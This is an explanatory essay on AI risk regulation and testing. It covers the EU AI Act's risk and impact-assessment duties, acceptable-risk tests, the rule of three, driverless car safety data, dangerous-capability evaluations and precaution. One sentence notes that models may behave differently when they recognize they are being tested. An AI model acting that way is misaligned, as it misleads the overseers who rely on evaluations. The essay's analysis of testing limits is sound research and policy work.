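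The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A company with excellent filters would therefore not breach the ban merely because one user found a way around them, but it would have to fix the weakness. Deployers breach the ban if they use a system to make such material deliberately, but not if they produce it by accident. Someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so dealing with that person is left to other laws, such as criminal law.

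Even an outright ban can contain an obligation of conduct. A ban on every system that could produce a prohibited image would have removed almost every capable image generator from the market.

### What deployers must assess under Article 27

A provider cannot know everything about how a particular city will use its system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, to private organizations that provide public services, and to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these public services. An ordinary private employer that sorts job applications with AI does not have to do the assessment.

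The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if those risks materialize, including how it will handle complaints

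The deployer then reports the results to the authority that supervises the market. It must update the assessment if any of these elements changes.

This list does not require the deployer to reduce any of the risks, judge whether they are acceptable or explain why it needs AI at all. The only measures the deployer has to describe are human oversight and what it will do if a risk materializes. A city could report that the software will probably leave some families without rent money, describe how its caseworkers will oversee it, name an official to handle complaints, and then switch it on. Other rules would still apply, including discrimination law and the Act's own requirements for human oversight. UNESCO's voluntary questionnaire goes further than the list because it includes questions about alternatives to AI and about the circumstances in which the team would stop the system.

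National governments may be able to fill the gap. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum, so member states may require more rigorous scrutiny. It contrasts this with providers' duties, which are the same throughout the EU and serve mainly to let AI products circulate freely in its market. A member state could therefore require its cities to abandon systems that pose severe risks to rights, but it could not easily impose a stricter version of Article 9 on providers.

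*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines whether the assessment adequately protects people's rights, paying particular attention to vulnerability and to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A single row for "claimants" could easily hide harm to such people. The benefits system might work well for most women and most immigrants but badly for immigrant women, whose work histories differ from those in its training data.

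### Which duties apply today

Articles 9 and 27 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them.

| Duty | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
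| Article 9 for listed uses such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, all nine bans apply, as do separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but no provider yet has to judge a residual risk acceptable under Article 9.

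Older systems have even longer to comply. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the requirements apply only once the provider significantly changes the design. The provider may keep selling new units of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefits software, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Hiring software sold to private companies has no such deadline, so a supplier that releases it in November 2027 and never significantly changes it may never have to comply. This gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design even if a safer one is available.

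The EU justified the delay mainly by citing a lack of technical standards and national enforcement authorities. It also made Article 27 easier to comply with. Deployers may now reuse or refer to relevant parts of their impact assessment under data protection law, and the Commission's AI Office must provide a template that allows this.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. Critics who think Article 9 demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay, since the EU moved the date without clarifying what "acceptable" means.

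### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires each state that joins to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should take into account how severe and how likely the possible effects are. States must also provide for monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use.

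Like Article 9, this is a duty to manage risk, and the word "mitigating" implies that some risk will remain. The convention does not specify how much. It does not itself ban any use of AI, but each state must consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

To help states carry out Article 16, a committee of the Council of Europe adopted an optional method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It grew out of the framework that Leslie, Burr and colleagues proposed in 2021, and has four parts:

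1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team looks for risk factors in the system's purpose, its design and the place where people will use it. It decides whether AI is suitable at all and how much further assessment the project needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team finds out who may be affected and consults them.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The team rates each possible harm by its scale, its scope, how far it can be reversed and how probable it is.
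4. **Mitigation plan.** The team tries to avoid each harm. If it can't, it reduces the harm, then restores the victims' situation as far as possible, and compensates them for what it cannot restore.

The team repeats the process as the system or its surroundings change. The factors in the third part are nearly the same as UNESCO's, but HUDERIA's order of measures prevents a team from substituting compensation for prevention. If the benefits office could avoid wrongly stopped payments by having caseworkers make the decisions, it could not set up a fund to repay the victims instead. Under HUDERIA, each organization still decides when the remaining risk is low enough.

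The convention has many signatories but few ratifications. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories on 15 June 2026, when Albania signed. Signing alone does not bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 but is not a member state. In the summer of 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still gave no date for the convention's entry into force for the EU.

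Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles and duties directly to private businesses or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Two countries could therefore treat the same hiring software quite differently while both complying with the convention.

### What standards add

Neither the convention nor the AI Act contains much technical detail. Standards are supposed to provide it, but organizations already have a confusing number of methods to choose from. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found 16 reasonably concrete frameworks for assessing AI risk in November 2022. Government agencies had published nine of them. Only five arranged their questions by ethical principle, as UNESCO's questionnaire now does.

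ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025 by the two main international standards organizations, offers guidance on impact assessments for AI. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible, what to record and who should approve the result. It also covers effects on individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse. Its most useful addition to UNESCO's tool is the advice to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. For example, a company might decide that any system affecting people's housing needs approval from its board. But the company chooses the thresholds, and the standard is voluntary.

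The European standards will have more legal force. If a provider follows a "harmonized" standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and officially listed, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The provider may use another method, but it must show that the method meets those requirements. Much of what Article 9 means in practice will therefore depend on the European standard for AI risk management.

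That standard does not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one harmonized standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Europe could not simply adopt the existing international guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, because it treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while Article 9 is about risks to people. For example, if the benefits supplier faces no penalty for wrongly stopped payments, such errors barely affect its objectives, even though Article 9 is meant to reduce them.

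Even a finished standard may not settle how much risk is acceptable. The international standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not set them itself. If the AI standard follows this model, it will specify how providers document their judgment but leave the judgment to them. There is a good argument for this restraint. Companies have a strong influence in standards bodies and few members of the public take part, so engineering committees are poorly suited to decide questions such as how many families may wrongly lose their benefits.

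### Four tests for acceptable risk

Lawyers disagreed over the word "acceptable" while the AI Act was still being negotiated. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written at that time, calls the Commission's original approach "unworkable". The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible", a duty that would have had no clear end because a company can nearly always run more tests. The paper supports amendments from the European Parliament that would have allowed reasonableness, costs and benefits to be considered. It also recommends more involvement by the people affected and more guidance from regulators.

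The final text is a compromise. Providers need to deal only with risks they can "reasonably" reduce, and design measures have to be "technically feasible". But the central phrase, "judged to be acceptable", has no such qualification, and the text provides no test for it. Regulators in other fields use four main tests, which can lead to different conclusions.

The British test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to a 1949 case about a miner killed when a coal mine roadway collapsed. Under this test, an employer must take a safety measure unless the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses this test, together with precaution and proportionality, to interpret the Act's "acceptable residual risk".

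Another approach is to set a fixed numerical limit. Britain's safety regulator has treated a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industry may normally impose on a member of the public. It regards a yearly risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, the industry must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

One test requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. French railways have used this test for new equipment. A cost-benefit test requires the total benefits to be greater than the total costs, including the harm.

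Suppose the benefits software would wrongly stop payments to 100 of the city's 100,000 eligible claimants each year, and that the caseworkers it replaces made 200 such mistakes. Each mistake does harm that the city values at €1,500, and the software saves €5 million a year. Having a caseworker check each decision would prevent 90 of the 100 mistakes and cost €200,000. All these figures are invented. The city wants to know whether it can do without the check:

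| Test | Calculation | Acceptable without the check? |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable | The check costs €200,000 and prevents €135,000 of harm, which is not grossly disproportionate | No |
| Fixed limit of one mistake per 500 claimants | The rate is one in 1,000 | Yes |
| Comparison with current practice | 100 mistakes instead of 200 | Yes |
| Cost-benefit | €5 million saved against €150,000 of harm, and the check costs more than it prevents | Yes |

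A fixed limit is easy to verify, but a supplier that has met it has no reason to go further, even if it could prevent more mistakes at almost no cost. The comparison with current practice has the same flaw as the counterfactual account of harm. If the old caseworkers rejected nearly everyone from Clara's neighborhood, software that rejected slightly fewer would pass. The cost-benefit test allows the taxpayers' savings to outweigh the claimants' losses, and its result depends heavily on valuing each mistake at €1,500. At €2,500, the check would be worth its cost.

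Of these tests, the British one best suits a duty to preclude harm, because it expects the provider to take every available measure unless the provider can show that one is excessive. It also fits Article 9's order of measures fairly well. Its weakness is that "grossly" is vague, and a provider judging for itself will tend to find expensive measures grossly disproportionate. The test also needs a fixed limit, since a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be terrible. If no affordable measure could stop the software from cutting off a tenth of all claimants, the city should not use it.

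Article 9 may be stricter than the British test in one respect, because its text limits design measures to what is technically feasible, without mentioning cost. Removing the software's power to stop payments is feasible, so a strict regulator could insist on it even if the city lost most of its savings. A more lenient regulator could point to the article's allowance for an "appropriate balance" when providers implement the Act's requirements together. The Commission must issue guidelines on these requirements, which could settle the question before the courts do.

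### Can fundamental rights be traded like physical risks?

Accepting that a certain number of women will suffer discrimination sounds much worse than accepting, as engineers do, that a certain number of brakes will fail. The campaign group Access Now argued in *The EU Should Regulate AI on the Basis of Rights, Not Risks* (2021) that human rights are not negotiable, and that companies must respect them whatever a system's level of risk. On this view, Article 9 is wrong to list fundamental rights alongside health and safety, because a company should not decide that a violation is acceptable.

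Most rights already have limits, but this answers only part of the objection. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to restrict rights if it respects their essence and the restriction is necessary and proportionate. For instance, a city may look into claimants' bank accounts to detect fraud, although this intrudes on their privacy. But the Charter allows deliberate restrictions that serve a legitimate aim. Stopping a payment by mistake serves no aim, so nobody can justify it to the claimant as a proportionate restriction of her rights.

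A better reply is that a risk to a right is different from a violation of it. Every way of deciding benefit claims, including the most careful human one, will sometimes deprive people of money they are entitled to. Somebody has to decide how much to spend on preventing such errors, and refusing to estimate them does not make them rarer. When a provider judges a residual risk acceptable, it decides that it has done enough to be allowed to sell the system, without denying that the people still harmed have a complaint.

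Complying with Article 9 does not make discrimination lawful, so a woman whom the software wrongly rejects can still rely on ordinary discrimination law. But she may never discover why she was rejected, which makes her right to complain less useful than it looks.

The objection is strongest against the cost-benefit test, which lets a gain for some people justify a violation of other people's rights. Under the United Nations' principles for business, companies may not make that trade. The objection is also strong when the errors are concentrated in one group. If the 100 mistakes are spread randomly among the city's claimants, each claimant faces the same small risk, and most could reasonably accept it in return for faster decisions. If 90 of the mistakes concern immigrant women, the average error rate is the same, but those women have good reason to reject the system. A provider that looks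 only at the average would miss this, so it has to estimate the risk for each group separately.

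## Why can testing not prove that harm will not occur?

Testing can show that an AI system probably causes a particular harm less often than some limit, but it cannot show that the harm will never occur. Suppose the benefits supplier has set a limit of one wrongly stopped payment per 1,000 eligible claimants. If its tests find no mistakes, a simple formula called the rule of three gives the number of claims it needs to have tested before it can say that it meets this limit.

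### The rule of three

In the 1990s, surgeons who had taken up endoscopic surgery began to report long series of operations without a death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a complication missing from one series may still occur in the next. If a complication has not occurred in any of *n* patients, its true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*. They took this rule from *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a co-author.

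To derive the rule, suppose the software has the same probability *p* of wrongly stopping each eligible claimant's payment, and that the claims are independent of each other. The probability that it handles one claim correctly is 1 − *p*, so the probability that it handles all *n* correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

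> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

If the supplier tests 3,000 eligible claims and finds no mistakes, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The supplier has just met its limit, which still allows about 100 wrongly stopped payments a year in the city. The software may in fact make far fewer mistakes, or none, but a test of this size can't distinguish between these possibilities:

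| True rate of wrongly stopped payments | Mistakes a year among 100,000 eligible claimants | Chance that a test on 3,000 claims finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 97% |

A city that took "preclude" literally would want a year with no mistakes. To have a 95% chance of such a year, it would need an error rate of about 5 in 10 million claims. By the rule of three, showing this rate at 95% confidence would take about 5.8 million claims without a mistake, which is 58 years of operation.

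The rule works only when the test finds no mistakes. If it finds one, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the supplier would need about 4,700 claims instead of 3,000 to stay within its limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule because it loses its simplicity in such cases, and because adding several bounds together makes the total too pessimistic. For example, if the supplier looked for ten different faults in the same 3,000 claims and found none, adding ten bounds of 0.1% would give 1%. But no claim had any of the ten faults, so the bound for all of them together is still 0.1%. A provider that has to judge both single hazards and the whole system, as the EU's AI Act requires, should therefore calculate the overall bound directly.

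### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone raised it about AI. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. Observing the first failure would therefore take an average of more than 1.1 million years with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A reliable estimate of the failure rate would require several failures, which would take even longer.

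The requirement is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the usual limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system, and each aircraft has many systems.

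Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for a tester who starts with no other information, a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next *t* hours. Such a tester would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running for another billion without failure.

Even if testers fix every fault they find, testing cannot prove that harm will not occur, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini took from a command and control system, the first 40 failures took 6,380 units of running time, by which point the program would run for about 289 units between failures. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the interval had risen to only 1,054 units, so almost twelve times as much running time had made the program less than four times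 as reliable. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Bridge builders can test for rare dangers by making the test harsher than real use, because a bridge that holds 60 tonnes will almost certainly hold 40. Software has no comparable measure of stress, since a program can handle a million difficult inputs and fail on an easy one with an unusual combination of details. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognizing that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

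Software that makes slow, separate decisions is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. The benefits software could get through 5.8 million old claims in about a week, but somebody would then have to check whether each payment it stopped was a mistake. If it stopped one in 20 and each check took 20 minutes, one caseworker would need more than 50 years. The city could hire 50 caseworkers, but it would still have to find 5.8 million suitable claims. Its own claims would go back 58 years, to a time when the benefit rules and the claimants' jobs were quite different.

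### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of makers trying to establish an AI system's safety from experience. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles such cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their benchmark was American human drivers, whose rates in 2013 were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

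| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if the cars have no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

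The top row uses the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the distance required would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

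Young (2020) disagreed with Kalra and Paddock in *Automated Driving System Safety*, finding that developers typically need only millions of miles to validate a fleet's safety with respect to fatal crashes. Sweden was an exception at 1.9 billion miles, because its human drivers already have so few fatal crashes. The disagreement is partly about what the miles are meant to show. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million is also "in the millions", and their estimates in the billions are for measuring a death rate precisely or proving a modest improvement. A large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect.

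The results since then partly support both sides. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. The count is small, but chance can't explain the difference. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 7.8 crashes over that distance, which is still less than a seventh of the human figure.

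Waymo's comparison does not give a bound on the death rate, even though the distance is also very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. Their figure assumes that nobody dies, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths and serious injuries in one category.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, covered a shorter period and used stricter checks. The researchers read the report on each crash and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The institute's president said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the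 cars are safer "on a limited scale".

Teoh and his co-authors found no fatal crashes, but this is among the least informative results in the study. Human drivers had about 0.02 fatal crash involvements per million miles, so over 50 million miles they would have had about one, and about a third of the time they would have had none by luck alone. By the rule of three, the fatal crash rate of Waymo's cars could have been as high as 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. The study could not settle the danger to cyclists either. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo's own data now cover over five times the distance and include 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

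Even such large numbers apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The cities in Waymo's data get hardly any snow, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new cities or other companies. They could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because only Waymo published the necessary mileage. They also point out that nearly half of Waymo's crashed cars were empty, so there were fewer people inside to be hurt. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it shows little about how well the cars drive.

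Even a much lower crash rate leaves some harm. Waymo's figures imply about 180 crashes in which somebody was injured, whoever was at fault. The company obtained its best evidence by running a commercial service on public roads, so other road users faced the risk while it was still collecting that evidence.

### What the formula takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the claims the system will handle in use. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about all reliability testing. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and nobody knows how to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. If the supplier tests its software on claims from a quiet suburb, where most people have one employer and a regular salary, the bound of 0.1% applies to that suburb but not to a district where many people work irregular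 shifts for several employers.

Even a representative sample can contain too few claims from a particular group. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 claims come from immigrant women. With no mistakes among these 60, the bound for the group is 3/60, or 5%. The supplier could truthfully report a rate below 0.1% for claimants in general even if the software wrongly stopped the payments of one immigrant woman in 25. To support the 0.1% limit for immigrant women, the supplier would have to test 3,000 of their claims.

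Some dangers are so rare that no sample is likely to include them. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which hit the pedestrian and dragged them along the road. A tester who drove millions of ordinary miles would probably never meet this situation, so somebody would have to imagine it and build a test for it. Language models are even harder to cover, because users can type anything and some will search for inputs that make the model fail. The failure rate on randomly chosen inputs is almost irrelevant when a determined attacker is choosing them.

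The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the supplier creates its 3,000 claims by changing the names and dates on 30 real ones, it may have little more than 30 independent trials, and a bound near 10%. Mistakes in real use can also be linked. If a large employer redesigned its payslips, the software might misread all of them and stop 4,000 payments in one night. The city could not foresee this from an average of a few mistakes a month.

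Updates are a more serious problem for AI than for most machines. Repairing a fault may improve a program, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make it worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. Strictly, each new version starts with no track record. If the supplier updates its software every month, the city sees about 8,300 eligible claims per version. Even if all of them go well, the bound is 0.036%, or 36 wrongly stopped payments a year. The city could use the software for decades without a known mistake and never establish a tighter bound from the current version's record alone. Discarding the earlier record is too strict if an update only changes the color of a button, but retraining a model can alter its answers to questions unrelated to the reason for retraining.

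A clean test also covers only the harms that the testers looked for and could recognize. If the caseworkers who check the results notice only half of the wrongly stopped payments, a test with no reported mistakes is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.2%, rather than 0.1%. Other harms may not show up in the results at all. If a claimant finds the new system so humiliating that she stops applying, the test will not record a wrongly rejected claim.

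Finally, models may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

### How quickly a negative result can expire

Some tests look for a dangerous ability rather than a mistake, and when they find nothing, that result depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 out of 10 attempts.

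A tester who made only one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing Mythos Preview fail. With three attempts, the chance that all would fail would still have been about one in three. Even ten failures out of ten would not have ruled out the ability, because a model with a 26% success rate has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. Better instructions, better tools or more computing time may also raise the success rate, so a test done with little effort can miss an ability that a patient criminal would find.

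Even a thorough test of today's models is a poor guide to what later models can do. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeds at them 73% of the time. A March 2025 report that no model could complete these tasks would have been correct at the time, but badly out of date by the time Mythos Preview arrived.

Companies use test results to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI had rated the cyber abilities of its model GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical", which is for models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help. That rating may have been right for Sol, but from early tests of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out the Critical level. A policy that assumed OpenAI's models were below that level would have needed revising as soon as Astra arrived.

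Another negative result may soon be out of date. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of tests, up from 17% for Sol, but that neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Those failures are evidence about what GPT-6 Astra can do under Irregular's conditions, but only weak evidence about what the next model will be able to do.

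Testers can estimate how long a negative result will remain valid if they know how fast abilities are growing. AISI measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability, defining length as the time human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If a model fails at tasks four times as long as those it can reliably complete, new models would be able to do them after 16 months at the earlier pace, or little more than nine at the later pace. Since the estimate changed this much within three months, a careful company would repeat its tests with every new model rather than rely on a predicted date.

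### When is finding nothing informative?

A negative test result is evidence that a harm is absent only to the extent that the test would have revealed the harm if it existed. A parent who glances into the kitchen and sees no child by the stove has good evidence that no child is there, because a child would be easy to see. The same glance is no evidence that the room is free of carbon monoxide, which is invisible.

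The rarer the mistakes the city is worried about, the less it learns from the benefits test. Suppose that before the test, the city thinks the software is equally likely to make no mistakes or to make one per 1,000 eligible claims. After 3,000 claims without a mistake, the probability that the software makes mistakes falls from 50% to about 5%. If the suspected rate is instead one mistake per 10,000 claims, the same result lowers that probability only from 50% to 43%.

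A tester should therefore decide which rate of harm would matter before choosing the number of trials. A bound of one in 1,000 may be enough when the harm is an hour wasted on a form. It probably isn't enough when the harm is a family's eviction, and no feasible number of ordinary trials would be enough for an error that could kill thousands of people at once. The tester can also check how sensitive the test is. For example, the supplier could secretly add 50 claims that an earlier version got wrong and count how many of the mistakes its reviewers notice. A clean result on the other claims deserves some trust if they notice 48, but much less if they notice 20.

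Knowledge from outside the test matters too. Suppose two programs each process 3,000 test claims without a mistake, but one can stop payments and the other has no connection to the payment system. The rule of three gives both the same bound of 0.1%, although the second program can't stop anybody's payment by itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the calculation as a "prior" estimate, which the test results then update. It warns that using the 95% bound to be cautious can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends being "candid" over "conservative". A hospital that treated 3/*n* as the actual risk of a new device might reject it in favor of an older one that is known to be worse, because the new one has been used on fewer patients.

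Candor is harder when the prior knowledge is mainly the developer's confidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe a tester who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test begins. A test without failures then adds almost nothing, so the claim depends almost entirely on whether there were good grounds for that belief.

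A supplier's good record rarely provides such grounds. If a company's methods have produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and nothing else is known about them, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will also succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is therefore still a one in 12 chance that the eleventh system will fall short. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new system is like the old ones.

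## Who must prove what before a system is released?

Suppose the benefits supplier has tested its software on 1,000 eligible claims and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be 3 in 1,000, three times the supplier's limit, or it could be close to zero. Testing more claims would narrow the range, but the city wants to start next month. The city could use the software unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, or refuse it until somebody shows that it is safe. The evidence shows neither, so whether the city uses the software depends on which rule it adopts.

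The two rules differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. American law applies one rule to drugs and the other to dietary supplements. A company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A supplement maker can usually start selling without approval, and the agency has to prove that a product is unsafe before it can force it off the market. Most AI systems, like most supplements, have reached the public without prior approval.

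Which rule is better depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *B* the benefit of releasing it if it is safe, and *L* the loss from releasing it if it is dangerous. On average, releasing it is better than withholding it if:

> (1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L)

If the possible loss equals the possible benefit, the city should use any system that is more likely safe than dangerous. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, it should use the system only if the probability of danger is below 1%. Withholding every system until it is 95% likely to be safe makes sense if the loss is 19 times the benefit. The benefit would have to be 19 times the loss to justify releasing every system unless it is 95% likely to be dangerous. The benefit might be that much larger for a spelling corrector, but hardly for a model that could help somebody make a biological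 weapon.

### Weak and strong precaution

The formula is of little use when nobody knows *p*, which is common with new technology. The precautionary principle deals with such cases, but its versions differ greatly in strength.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Under it, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They can still reject a measure as too expensive, and the principle does not specify who must prove what.

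At a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin, scientists, lawyers and campaigners produced a much stronger version, the Wingspread Statement. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, has no condition about cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. UNESCO's duty similarly applies to "any harm". Under paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, people who choose an AI system should also justify that choice, so they must at least give reasons. UNESCO doesn't specify what should happen if the reasons are inconclusive.

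The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), accepts the weak versions but argues that the strong one blocks every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that demands more evidence about a drug protects some patients from side effects but lets others die while they wait. A principle that forbids any action that threatens harm would therefore forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice new risks much more readily than the risks they already live with. For example, newspapers would report the cancers missed by software that reads breast scans, but few would count the cancers that tired radiologists missed while a hospital waited for more trials.

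One reply is to reserve the strong principle for catastrophes. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when nobody has reliable probabilities, the cautious option gives up little that people care about, and the other options could realistically end in disaster. Refusing to help anonymous users cultivate dangerous viruses meets these conditions fairly well. Nobody knows how likely an attack is, most people will never need the information, and the worst case is a pandemic.

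The reply works less well when either releasing or withholding a system could lead to disaster. A model that finds security flaws can help criminals break into hospital computers, but it can also help hospitals fix the flaws first. Withholding it isn't clearly the cautious option, especially if criminals will soon have something similar.

Another reason to wait is that some releases cannot be undone. A company that holds a model back for three months can still release it afterwards, but it can never recall the model's weights once it has published them. Waiting therefore keeps an option open, which has some value even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient whom the model could have helped may die during those three months.

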